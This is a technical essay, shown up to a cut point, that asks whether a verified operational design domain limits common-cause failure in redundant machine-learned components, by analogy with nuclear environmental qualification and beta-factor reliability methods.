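# Operational design domains and environmental qualification: whether a verified domain limits common-cause failure in redundant learned components

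## Redundant channels, common-cause failure and the operational design domain

Safety engineers often build in redundancy by giving the same job to two or more components, so that if one fails, another can still do it. A nuclear plant may have two temperature sensors in its reactor building, either of which can start a shutdown. An automated car may run two neural networks that detect pedestrians, either of which can apply the brakes. The value of redundancy depends almost entirely on whether the components fail independently.

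Suppose each sensor, or each network, fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the building is too hot or the pedestrian is there. If the failures are independent, the chance that both units fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If anything that makes one unit fail also makes the other fail, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands and the second unit adds no protection. Real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

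Nuclear engineers use environmental qualification to keep one harsh event from disabling both sensors. They gather evidence, from tests and analysis, that each sensor performs its safety function under stated stresses such as heat and humidity. Developers of automated cars and aircraft have something that looks similar, the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions in which an automated system should work. The resemblance suggests that an ODD might help keep the two neural networks from failing together, as qualification does for the two sensors.

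### Why redundant equipment fails together

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls each redundant unit a channel, meaning an element or group of elements that carries out a safety function independently of the others. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a field study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, that the standard counts an event as a common-cause failure only if it brings down the whole system. They count any failure of two or more components from one shared cause, at or near the same time, even if a system with four channels can carry on with the remaining two. The broader definition is more useful because it also includes near misses. Neither definition covers a chain reaction, in which one unit's failure creates the conditions that break the next.

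A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, which engineers would have to correct to prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is a property the channels share that exposes them to the same cause. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, the flow through a pipe starts to carry more sand (the root cause), and two similar valves wear out together because they sit on the same stretch of pipe (the coupling factor). Engineers can address the root cause by adding a filter to remove the sand, or weaken the coupling by moving a valve to another pipe or choosing a different kind of valve. For the sensors in the reactor building, heat is an obvious root cause, and the coupling factors are the shared room and perhaps a shared design. For the neural networks, the likely coupling factors are less familiar, such as shared training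 images or labelling rules.

Deciding what counts as a common-cause failure takes some judgement. During a fire at one installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. Investigators found that they all drew power from one hydraulic unit, which had just been overhauled and probably still had air in its lines. Although the event looked like a common-cause failure of the valves, Hauge and colleagues would ideally have analysts model such a unit as a separate source of failure. Two neural networks that read the same camera also share a component, and differences between the networks give little protection if the lens is dirty.

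The usual way to put a number on all this is the beta factor, written β: the fraction of a single channel's failures that also strike the other channels. If a channel fails at a rate λ (failures per hour of operation), β splits that rate into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The term (1 − β)λ covers failures confined to one channel, and βλ covers those in which the other channels fail too. The formula is for failure rates over time, but applying it to failures per demand gives a fair idea of its effect. If the two sensors each fail once in 1,000 demands and β is 6%, they fail together about 61 times in a million demands, 60 from shared causes and about one from coincidence. With β at 15%, they fail together about 151 times in a million, compared with once if their failures were fully independent.

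Those two percentages come from field data. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and proposed a β of 15% for process transmitters, the group that includes temperature sensors, where the industry's 2013 data handbook had assumed 6%. The new values were higher in all seven equipment groups, ranging from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% before. The event counts are small and uneven, with no common-cause events for some equipment on some installations and a great many on others, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The increase is clear, though, and the conclusion that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic seems right. Where field data are lacking, analysts can estimate β from a checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*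 (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) explains that the checklist also covers environmental control and testing.

### Components that learn from data

The pedestrian detector is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules about what a pedestrian looks like. Its developers collect images, label the people in them, and let an algorithm adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels.

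A network's performance depends on its training data. A distribution shift is a change that makes the inputs in service statistically different from those in training, such as the first snowfall for a network trained only on dry summer streets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, which changes how a scene looks (weather, lighting, a different sensor), from semantic shift, which changes what is in it, such as a class of object that the training images lacked. Snow on the road is a covariate shift. An individual input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. Such inputs are only a rough guide to failure, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and get a familiar-looking one wrong.

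Unlike a sensor, which drifts or corrodes and fails at some rate, a trained network with fixed parameters does not wear out. If it misses a pedestrian in a given image, it will normally miss that pedestrian every time it receives that image. The value of a redundant pair therefore depends on whether both networks fail on the same inputs. Theorists describe this with a difficulty function, which gives, for each input, the probability that a channel from a given development process fails on it.

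### The operational design domain

The standard definition of the ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a driverless truck that collects parts from a fenced-off sea port, in daylight only, and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

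A short specification for an imaginary city shuttle might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Road | Streets in one mapped district, with clear lane markings and traffic lanes 2.7 to 3.2 m wide |
| Speed | Up to 25 mph (40 km/h) |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour |
| Light | Daylight, or street lighting of at least 20 lux at crosswalks |

The lane widths follow a worked example from *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, in which Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write an ODD as computer code so that software can reject a value outside its permitted range. The rain limit is the upper limit of a band in ISO 34503, an international standard that provides a taxonomy of ODD conditions. Real specifications have many more lines.

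The term "operational design domain" (ODD) began with cars. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, trace it to J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. A note in an earlier edition (2016) lists ODD as the preferred term for many uses of an older expression, "driving mode". The US road-safety regulator's 2017 guidance suggested that an ODD should describe the specific conditions in which a system is meant to function. Developers still lacked a common vocabulary for those conditions, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) published one with definitions for weather, road surfaces, road users and so on. The consortium also held that only the manufacturer can set the ODD, and that no outside party could determine all of it by testing.

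Aviation adapted the concept from automotive use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) lists reasons why automotive guidance does not apply directly to aircraft, including stricter assurance requirements and the need to fit existing aviation regulations. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out its version in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024. Aircraft designers had always recorded operating conditions, but EASA judged that they did not do so formally enough for systems with learned components or in enough detail for choosing training data. EASA therefore distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the bundle of hardware and software that contains the trained model. This ODD refines the operational domain and guides both the collection of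 training data and the monitoring of inputs in flight.

Cappi and colleagues had to make that refinement for a landing aid, a network that finds the runway in a camera image. They could state the aircraft's domain with six numerical ranges, including 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, and at most 10 degrees of roll. But the network's input is pixels, so its own domain had to be defined in terms of images. Their first attempt was "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", limited only by a very large set of airports. They called this definition unexploitable. To narrow it, they had to work out where a runway can appear in the image for each permitted aircraft position. Weather needs a similar translation, for example into ranges of brightness and contrast.

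The European rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and in June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper.

### Change inside the domain

Snow would take the imaginary shuttle outside its specification. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still in conditions it can handle, could in principle detect this and stop the vehicle. An in-domain shift, by contrast, is a change in the inputs that lowers a learned component's performance even though every stated ODD condition, such as those in the table, still holds.

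Clothing is a good example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested automatic emergency braking in three cars on a track (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path in the dark. With the dummy in black and 20 lux of light on the crosswalk, the level US federal guidance recommends, a Honda CR-V slowed by an average of 39% and a Mazda CX-5 by 84%. When the researchers added reflective strips to the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern like the one on road workers' outfits, neither car slowed at any of the three light levels tested. A Subaru Forester stopped short of the dummy in every run but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%.

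The runs at 20 lux were within the shuttle's limits for both speed and lighting, unlike the darker runs, and the table does not cover pedestrian clothing. The tested cars technically had no ODD for emergency braking, because J3016 excludes it from its taxonomy. IIHS could not explain why the Honda and the Mazda performed poorly, and the tests did not establish whether a learned component was at fault. The results still matter for redundancy because two systems from different manufacturers failed on the same input, although a third handled it.

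### The question

An ODD is verified if the developer has evidence that each channel performs well enough in the stated conditions. Regulators already ask for evidence in roughly this form. EASA (2026), for example, describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Does such evidence limit common-cause failure among learned channels, as environmental qualification does among hardware channels?

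The first main objection is that the edges of an ODD are fuzzy. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. The feature keeps operating through a short stretch of faded lines but hands back control if the fading lasts longer, and the automated system itself decides when a temporary change warrants a handover. Dario and colleagues add that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the domain. The second main objection is that even if the boundary is sharp and the vehicle never crosses it, a shift within the domain may affect every redundant channel at once.

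## What environmental qualification does for redundant hardware

Engineers usually route the cables of redundant channels separately and put the electronics in different cabinets, so that a small fire or a leaking roof disables only one channel. This works less well inside a reactor building. If a pipe carrying hot, pressurised water breaks, steam can fill the building and surround two redundant temperature sensors, even if they are on opposite walls. Damaged fuel can add radiation. A third identical sensor would be exposed to the same steam, and engineers cannot move the sensors outside because they have to measure the temperature inside.

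The accident that creates the need for the sensors also creates the conditions most likely to break them. Suppose each sensor fails on one demand in 1,000 in ordinary air but on one in two in steam from a pipe break. Even if the sensors fail independently in the steam, both will fail in one pipe break out of four. The same calculation with the ordinary failure rate gives one in a million, and the plant would need about 20 of these sensors to reach that figure in steam.

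After environmental qualification, redundant sensors in the same room are still exposed to the same steam. But if each sensor really works about as well in steam as in ordinary air, the steam no longer causes failures, so the shared exposure doesn't matter.

### The official purpose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives avoiding common-cause failure as the reason for environmental qualification. Its staff assess licence applications with a manual called the Standard Review Plan. Section 3.11 of the plan, *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2007), defines qualification as a limited check on the design, which demonstrates that equipment can still perform its safety function under the severe stresses of a design basis event, "in order to avoid common-cause failure". Design basis events are the conditions a plant's designers must plan for, from normal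 operation to accidents and natural disasters.

The international counterpart is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide SSG-69, *Equipment Qualification for Nuclear Installations* (2021), which recommends qualification to confirm that equipment works reliably in operation and in accidents, and "to avoid vulnerability due to common cause failure". A late draft, the IAEA's *Equipment Qualification for Nuclear Installations* (2019), was more exact. It called qualification a "necessary condition" for preventing common-cause failures, and only those that occur because an item is not qualified for its job and the conditions it faces. That is close to circular, but it rightly does not promise that qualified channels will fail independently.

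The scope is narrow in other ways too. The US rule on electric equipment applies only in harsh environments, where an accident could make conditions significantly worse than in normal operation. In mild environments, the NRC generally relies on good design and a proper equipment specification. The IAEA draft leaves out internal fires, explosions and tornadoes because a plant's design generally shields equipment from them. Qualification is mainly for stresses that the plant cannot keep away from the equipment.

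### How the US rule arose

The main technical standard is IEEE 323, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The institute published it for trial use in 1971, added ageing in 1974, and issued further editions in 1984 and 2003. In 2016 the standard merged with its international equivalent. This history comes from *IEEE 323-2003 to IEC/IEEE 6078-323* (White and Konnik, 2017), written by officers of the working group that maintains the standard.

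Equipment in plants that were already running predated much of this. In January 1980 the NRC issued Bulletin 79-01B, which required the owners of these plants to review the qualification of their safety equipment. On 23 May the commissioners issued an order, CLI-80-21. The NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Class IE Equipment* (1980), a set of answers to questions from plant owners, explains that the order gave owners until 30 June 1982 to qualify all safety-related electrical equipment that an accident could expose to a harsh environment. Operating plants and newly licensed plants would follow different criteria.

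The deadline slipped, and in January 1983 the commission replaced it with a permanent rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 50.49). The rule gave existing plants until March 1985 at the latest, with extensions possible to November 1985 and, in exceptional cases, later. Owners did not have to requalify equipment that the commission had already required them to qualify under the earlier criteria.

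### From an equipment list to a tested sensor

A plant's owner first lists the electric equipment that must work during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down or limit a release of radiation. The list also includes equipment with no safety function whose failure could stop the safety equipment from working, and certain instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident.

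Next, engineers work out the conditions at each item's location. For temperature and pressure, they need a curve showing how each changes over time during the most severe accident in which the item has to work. They must also consider humidity, chemical sprays, radiation and, where relevant, flooding. The assumptions are deliberately harsh. If equipment faults could change the composition of an emergency spray, engineers assume the worst mixture that a single fault in the spray system could produce. The NRC's 1984 regulatory guide, *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety*, bases radiation levels after a major loss of coolant on the assumption that the core instantly releases all of its noble gases, half of its halogens (such as iodine) and 1% of its remaining fission products.

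Engineers therefore calculate most of these conditions, using computer models of how steam, heat and radioactive material would spread through that particular building. IEEE 323 includes sample temperature and pressure curves. Under the NRC guide, a plant may use them in place of its own curves only if an analysis shows that they apply there. Location also matters, because a sensor behind a shield may receive a much smaller radiation dose than an unshielded one at the same distance from the source.

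Engineers then age a test specimen. The rule requires it to be in the condition it would reach at the end of its installed life, so that the simulated accident tests it at its weakest. A new rubber seal may survive steam that would ruin one that has spent decades in a warm building. Two sensors installed in the same year will have equally old seals, so age is a coupling factor.

Few manufacturers can wait 40 years for this, so they speed it up with heat. The NRC guide mentions the Arrhenius theory, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature. If a material ages at absolute temperature T₁ in service and T₂ in the oven, the oven speeds up ageing by a factor of

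exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. Take a seal that spends its life at 50 °C and has an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolt. At 120 °C it ages about 600 times faster, so 24 days in the oven stand for 40 years of service. But if the true activation energy is 0.8 electronvolts, the same 24 days stand for only about 11 years. A hotter oven saves time but has its own risk, and the 2016 edition of IEEE 323 forbids temperatures that would change the nature of the material, as White and Konnik note.

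Heating equipment cannot reproduce every kind of ageing. The NRC guide lists oxygen diffusion, humidity and the build-up of deposits among the effects that made ageing uncertain, and states that the methods of 1984 could not simulate all the significant effects. It therefore combines artificial ageing with inspection and maintenance of selected equipment in the plant, aimed at deterioration that oven heating does not reproduce and that could disable several items together in an accident.

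After ageing the specimen, technicians simulate the accident in a test chamber. They run the temperature and pressure curve and add the spray at the point where it would start in a real event. They measure conditions close to the specimen, because conditions elsewhere in the chamber may differ. They also check its performance before, during and after the test, because equipment can fail without visible damage. A hot electric motor, for instance, may produce too little torque to drive its valve. Some failures last only a moment, such as a relay contact that opens and closes again, so technicians monitor for them continuously.

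Two stresses together can do more harm than they would separately. The rule requires engineers to consider these synergistic effects if they believe the effects are significant. When the guide came out, researchers were still investigating whether applying radiation and steam one after the other was a fair substitute for applying both at once.

Owners may qualify equipment by fully testing an identical item, but they may also test a similar item and justify the comparison by analysis, use experience with identical or similar equipment in similar conditions, supported by analysis, or combine analysis with partial test data. The 2016 edition of IEEE 323 accepts experience on its own only for mild environments. This restriction is reasonable because decades of good service in dry air provide little evidence of how equipment will perform in steam.

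### Margins and qualified life

The test conditions must be harsher than those calculated for the accident. Under the rule, engineers add margins for unquantified uncertainties, such as differences between units from the same production line and errors in the test instruments. They normally add these margins on top of any pessimistic assumptions already built into the calculated conditions.

The NRC guide accepts the margins suggested in the 1974 edition of IEEE 323, except the margin for time. Equipment that does its job within the first ten hours of an accident should keep working for at least one hour longer than the accident analysis assumes, unless the owner can justify less. For example, if the analysis assumes a sensor triggers a shutdown within two minutes, the sensor has to survive the simulated accident for at least 62 minutes.

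In 1980, the NRC staff explained why they required an extra hour even for a two-minute job. They accepted a test of a single unit, and that test had to represent accidents ranging from small pipe breaks to large ones. They considered time the most important margin for being confident that the equipment would finish its job, so the extra hour makes up for testing only one unit. This approach works best for stresses that get worse in a clear direction, such as higher temperature or longer duration, but many changes in a camera image have no such direction.

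A successful test gives the equipment a qualified life, the period of service for which the evidence shows that it would still perform acceptably. This period excludes the accident itself, so a sensor with a qualified life of 15 years should still work through an accident on the last day of its fifteenth year. After that, the owner must replace or refurbish it, or show that it has more life left. If ageing a specimen to the end of its installed life is impractical, engineers may choose a shorter period and replace the equipment sooner.

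Recent editions of IEEE 323 also recognise a qualified condition, which is the physical state the equipment was in when it passed the test. This is useful to operators who want to run a plant beyond its original licence. If a cable's insulation is in better condition than the test specimen's was when the simulated accident began, the cable may have useful life left whatever its age.

Owners must keep an auditable qualification file on each item of equipment for as long as it is in the plant or in storage, and replacements must also be qualified unless there are sound reasons to make an exception. The IAEA draft treats maintaining qualification as a separate phase, after setting the conditions and testing. It recommends a review whenever actual conditions differ from the expected ones, and after changes to parts or materials. For example, sensors in a room that runs 10 °C hotter than planned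 age faster than expected.

### What testing is worth in the beta factor

None of these documents quantifies how much qualification reduces common-cause failure. The closest thing to such a figure is the checklist for estimating β in Annex D of IEC 61508, part 6. The point values below come from a late draft, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997).

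Analysts go through a list of protective measures and add up the points for those that apply. Environmental testing is by far the largest item, giving 20 points if the system has passed tests for all relevant influences, such as temperature, vibration and humidity, to the level in recognised standards. For sensors, the next largest item gives 7.5 points if the channels rely on different physical principles. A separate item gives 4 points if the system will operate within the range of conditions over which it has been tested, without external help such as air conditioning.

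The 20 points consist of 10 in each of two columns. Points in the first column are for protection that becomes more effective when the equipment regularly tests itself. For failures that self-tests can detect, those points can count up to three times, which makes environmental testing worth as much as 40. For failures that self-tests cannot detect, analysts simply add the two columns and look up β for sensors in this table:

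| Total score | β for sensors |
|---|---|
| 120 or above | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 5% |
| Below 45 | 10% |

Suppose the two sensors in the reactor building score 60 points, including the 20 for environmental testing, which gives a β of 5%. Without the tests they would score 40, and β would be 10%. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail about 51 times in a million demands with the tests and about 101 times without them. By this method, environmental testing cuts the rate of joint failure by about half.

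How much the tests change β depends heavily on the pair's score without them. A pair that scores 69 with the tests and 49 without them has a β of 5% either way, so the tests appear to have no effect. The 20 points from the tests can change β by a factor of 2.5 at most, when they lift a pair from the 5% band to the 2% band. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist for this insensitivity, and point out that better separation between channels may not change β either.

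The overall method seems to have changed little. The first published edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000), keeps the annex and its tables. Hauge and colleagues report that β for sensors ranges from 1% to 10% in the 2010 edition, the same as in the draft. A draft of the next edition, which the IEC (2025) put out for a vote, also covers common-cause failures.

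The checklist's scores have a weak empirical basis. The drafters in 1997 knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures with which to calibrate them, so they relied on engineering judgement. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation in the 2010 edition of the basis for the values. The β of 15% that Hauge and colleagues propose for process transmitters is higher than the maximum the checklist can produce for a sensor.

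Field data also give an uncertain estimate of β, because the result depends on the formula used. In one example, Hauge and colleagues count 54 dangerous hidden failures among 346 level transmitters. Thirteen of these occurred in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, while treating each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 13%. The choice of formula therefore matters about as much as the 20 points for environmental testing do in the worked example. The checklist is good evidence that the committee's experts considered environmental testing the most valuable single defence on their list, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

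A more basic obstacle for learned components is that the method covers only hardware. The draft explains that β relates common-cause failures to random hardware failures, and that a calculation based on those failures cannot account for the complexity of software. It treats systematic failures such as software faults as impractical to model and leaves them to the development measures in another part of the standard. It also warns, with "NOT" in capitals, against assuming that the method gives an overall failure rate that includes software. A trained network is software, so the checklist cannot support a claim that testing two pedestrian detectors across their ODD halves their β.

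### Shared failures that qualification can miss

Channels can also fail together for reasons unrelated to steam or radiation. Between March and October 1987, several Rosemount Model 1153 and 1154 pressure transmitters, which convert pressure into an electrical signal, failed at Unit 3 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Rosemount confirmed that oil had gradually leaked out of the sealed sensing module, and in Bulletin 90-01 the NRC asked plants to identify transmitters that might be leaking.

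The NRC (1992) later explained that it was concerned because a transmitter could fail in this way in service without anyone noticing, and because the fault could be a common-mode failure, in which several units fail in the same manner. The NRC's *Loss of Fill-Oil in Rosemount Transmitters* also called the problem a "potentially undetected means of common mode failure". Rosemount attributed the leaks to a glass-to-metal seal inside the sensor. According to an NRC inspection report, the company did not tell all of its customers about the oil loss between about August 1984 and December 1988.

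Rosemount supplied these transmitters as nuclear safety-related equipment, which 10 CFR 50.49 covers wherever an accident could create a harsh environment. The leaks developed slowly and could start without an accident. A simulated accident shows whether a sound specimen can survive steam, but it may well miss a seal that fails in only some units after years of service. If both channels contain the same seal, they share this weakness in any environment.

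Engineers can also get the conditions wrong. The NRC review plan describes electrical enclosures that stood above the plant's flood level but had no drainage holes, so moisture that got in could collect and submerge the components. The calculated flood level may have been correct, but it did not account for water collecting inside the enclosures. Under the plan, reviewers now check for drainage holes or other protection, or else for equipment qualified to work under water.

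The largest collection of such events comes from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange, in which nine countries pool their nuclear operating experience. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events, including milder ones in which components deteriorated without failing completely. Every redundant component failed in 173 of the events.

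The share of events caused by the environment is hard to determine. The project has published a study of 64 events due to external factors, about 3% of the total, and is working on another of 85 events that involve ageing, about 4%. Neither figure measures how common these causes are. For example, the analysts limited the ageing set to keep it manageable, so the true share of events that involve ageing could be larger.

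The project's main finding about complete failures was that human actions in design or operation were the dominant cause, ahead of manufacturing faults. Chatri and colleagues point out that redundant components all undergo the same maintenance procedure, often by the same staff, so one mistake can affect every channel. They suggest using different people for testing and maintenance. Steam testing would not prevent a technician from miscalibrating both sensors in the same way.

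Few recorded events are environmental. Severe accidents are rare, so the database mostly reflects ordinary operation, in which harsh conditions seldom arise. Qualification may also have prevented some events that would otherwise be in it. A count of failures cannot separate these explanations, so the low number does not show that qualification is unimportant.

The database also contains ten events in digital instrumentation and control. Every redundant component failed in five of them, compared with 8% of events across all equipment. Ten events are too few for a reliable rate, and digital equipment can fail through its hardware as well as its software. Chatri and colleagues expect nuclear plants to use more digital systems, and for now the project is using these events for qualitative lessons.

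## The case that a verified domain does the same job for learned components

Two qualified sensors in the same room are still exposed to the same heat, but the heat does not make them fail. The argument for the ODD applies this reasoning to two pedestrian detectors. They are exposed to the same rain, but if each works as well in rain as in dry weather, the rain cannot make them fail together.

Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and one in ten in heavy rain, and that 5% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain. Even if the networks fail independently in each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian about 501 times in a million, and 500 of those misses happen in heavy rain. Developers could collect more rainy images and retrain both networks until each misses only one in 1,000 in heavy rain too, which cuts the joint misses to about one in a million. Or they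 could exclude heavy rain from the ODD and keep the shuttle in its depot during it, which gives about the same joint miss rate for the pedestrians the shuttle does meet. Nuclear engineers can't exclude the harsh conditions in this way, because their sensors have to work when the pipe breaks.

The ODD appears to have two other advantages. Developers use it before training to decide which images to collect, whereas a type test, the full test of a specimen, comes after the design is finished. If both teams have to collect images for every condition in the ODD, they are less likely to share a gap, such as having no images of crosswalks at night. The second advantage is that a network with fixed parameters does not wear out, so its developers don't have to simulate ageing.

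### Matching the steps

Each main step of qualification has a plausible counterpart for a learned component:

| Qualifying a sensor | Counterpart for a learned component | Example for the city shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Service conditions at the sensor's location | ODD parameters and their ranges | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour, at least 20 lux at crosswalks |
| Type test in simulated accident conditions | Evidence that test data cover the ODD and that the component performs well on them | Test images from all combinations of rain and lighting |
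| Margin beyond the calculated conditions | Training and test data from beyond the edge of the ODD | Images taken in rain of 10 mm per hour |
| Limits on where the sensor may be installed | Runtime monitoring | The shuttle stops if the rain exceeds its limit |
| Qualified life | Revalidation after a set period or a change | New tests when the city replaces its street lights |

These pairings are a reconstruction, but published work on aircraft comes close to two of them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Fateh Kaakai and three colleagues, allows a model's domain to be larger than that of the whole system "to provide robustness", which is also the purpose of a margin. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) links a network's failure probability to the period in which its inputs should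 remain stable, much as a qualified life limits how long a test result holds. Neither paper mentions environmental qualification. The other three pairings are based only on the steps having similar purposes.

EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, is revising its test procedures for the environmental conditions that airborne equipment must withstand. It is also preparing a standard for machine learning. The president's report in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the two projects together but does not compare them.

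### Describing the domain of an aircraft component

Like EASA, Kaakai and colleagues derive the ODD of a learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. They also give the trained model inside the component its own domain, which may differ from the component's.

Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust, or brightness and blur if the input comes from a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify which faults the component must handle, such as a failed actuator, and they matter for redundancy because a channel may have to keep working in an aircraft that is already damaged.

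Each parameter has a range of permitted values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often each value occurs. Two ranges together make a rectangle, but the true domain is often smaller because some combinations are impossible or forbidden. In the paper's example, a learned component works during take-off, at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and at speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. The combination of 15,000 feet and Mach 0 is outside the domain because the aircraft would be standing on a runway, and no runway is that high. The developers also have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software must then route any lower readings away from the model.

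The authors then classify data by their position relative to the edge of the domain:

| Class | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that lies outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
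| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the stated limits, but outside if the developers had included a further parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The classes help engineers choose a defence. The model has to behave correctly at edges and feasible corners, and a monitor can watch for extreme values. If an input is an outlier, the system can switch to a function that does not use machine learning. Comparing independent sensors may expose an inlier. Some outliers show that the specification is wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the product is meant for them too, the developers have to raise the limit.

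Novelty data are the most troublesome class, and they closely resemble the in-domain shifts that worry critics of the ODD. In the example, the developers specified only altitude and speed. Warm air lowers the Mach number that corresponds to a given airspeed, so the model receives a reading that looks normal and gives a response meant for a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues accept that a monitor may not detect such data. If it could, they reason, the developers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. They recommend searching thoroughly for parameters before training, and revising the domain when tests or service experience reveal one that the developers missed.

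This answer is reasonable, and nuclear engineers also correct their assumptions as they learn more. But it reduces the problem one parameter at a time, and two channels built to the same specification will both lack any parameter the specification still omits. The paper does not address that risk because it mainly considers single models and leaves combinations of models to future work.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

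The standard method for estimating β covers only hardware, and aviation has a similar tradition. Engineers give hardware a permitted failure probability, but for software they rely on a rigorous development process. Pai argues that a learned component can have a failure probability too. A fixed network always gives the same response to the same input, but the inputs themselves arrive with some frequency. Let w(x) be 1 if the network's response to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs. Then

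probability of failure = Σ w(x) P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The ODD matters because it determines which inputs can occur and, if its developers specify it carefully, how often. A detector that misses people in snow has a low failure probability in Cairo and a much higher one in Oslo, although the network is identical.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in two out of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network's errors in the 12 images were independent, the system could meet this target even if the network missed the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10%, and at that rate the system would miss about one sign in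 20,000.

The next step is to decide how many test images are enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of random samples. For the measured error to lie within ε of the true error, except with probability δ, the number of independent test images n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 0.001. These values require a test set of 26,393 images, drawn from a distribution that represents the intended operating conditions. Of the works discussed here, this is the most complete counterpart to a type test, because it starts from a safety target and derives a specific test size. It also requires far more evidence than the single specimen the NRC staff accepted in 1980.

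However, 12 images of the same sign, taken moments apart, are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and uses the calculation only to set requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic, correlated data. This precaution is essential. If 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses other signs in 9% of images, its overall miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement for single images. Yet the system misses at least 100 signs in 10,000, which is 50 times the target. The 12 images act like 12 redundant channels, and the faded paint is a common cause of failure in all of them.

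Testing whole encounters would expose the problem. If the system confirmed every one of about 15,000 independently chosen signs, its developers could be 95% confident that it met the target. Pai's requirement for the complete component is the one that protects against shared failures, so developers should also test redundant networks together as well as separately.

Pai points out that the example has a stricter target because it has only one channel, and that engineers could demand less of each component in a design with redundancy or diversity. Lowering the requirement is safe only if the channels fail separately often enough, which an ODD alone does not establish.

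### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, makes a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for adequate data quality. It also calls for confidence that models generalise to unseen data and remain robust "in all foreseeable conditions".

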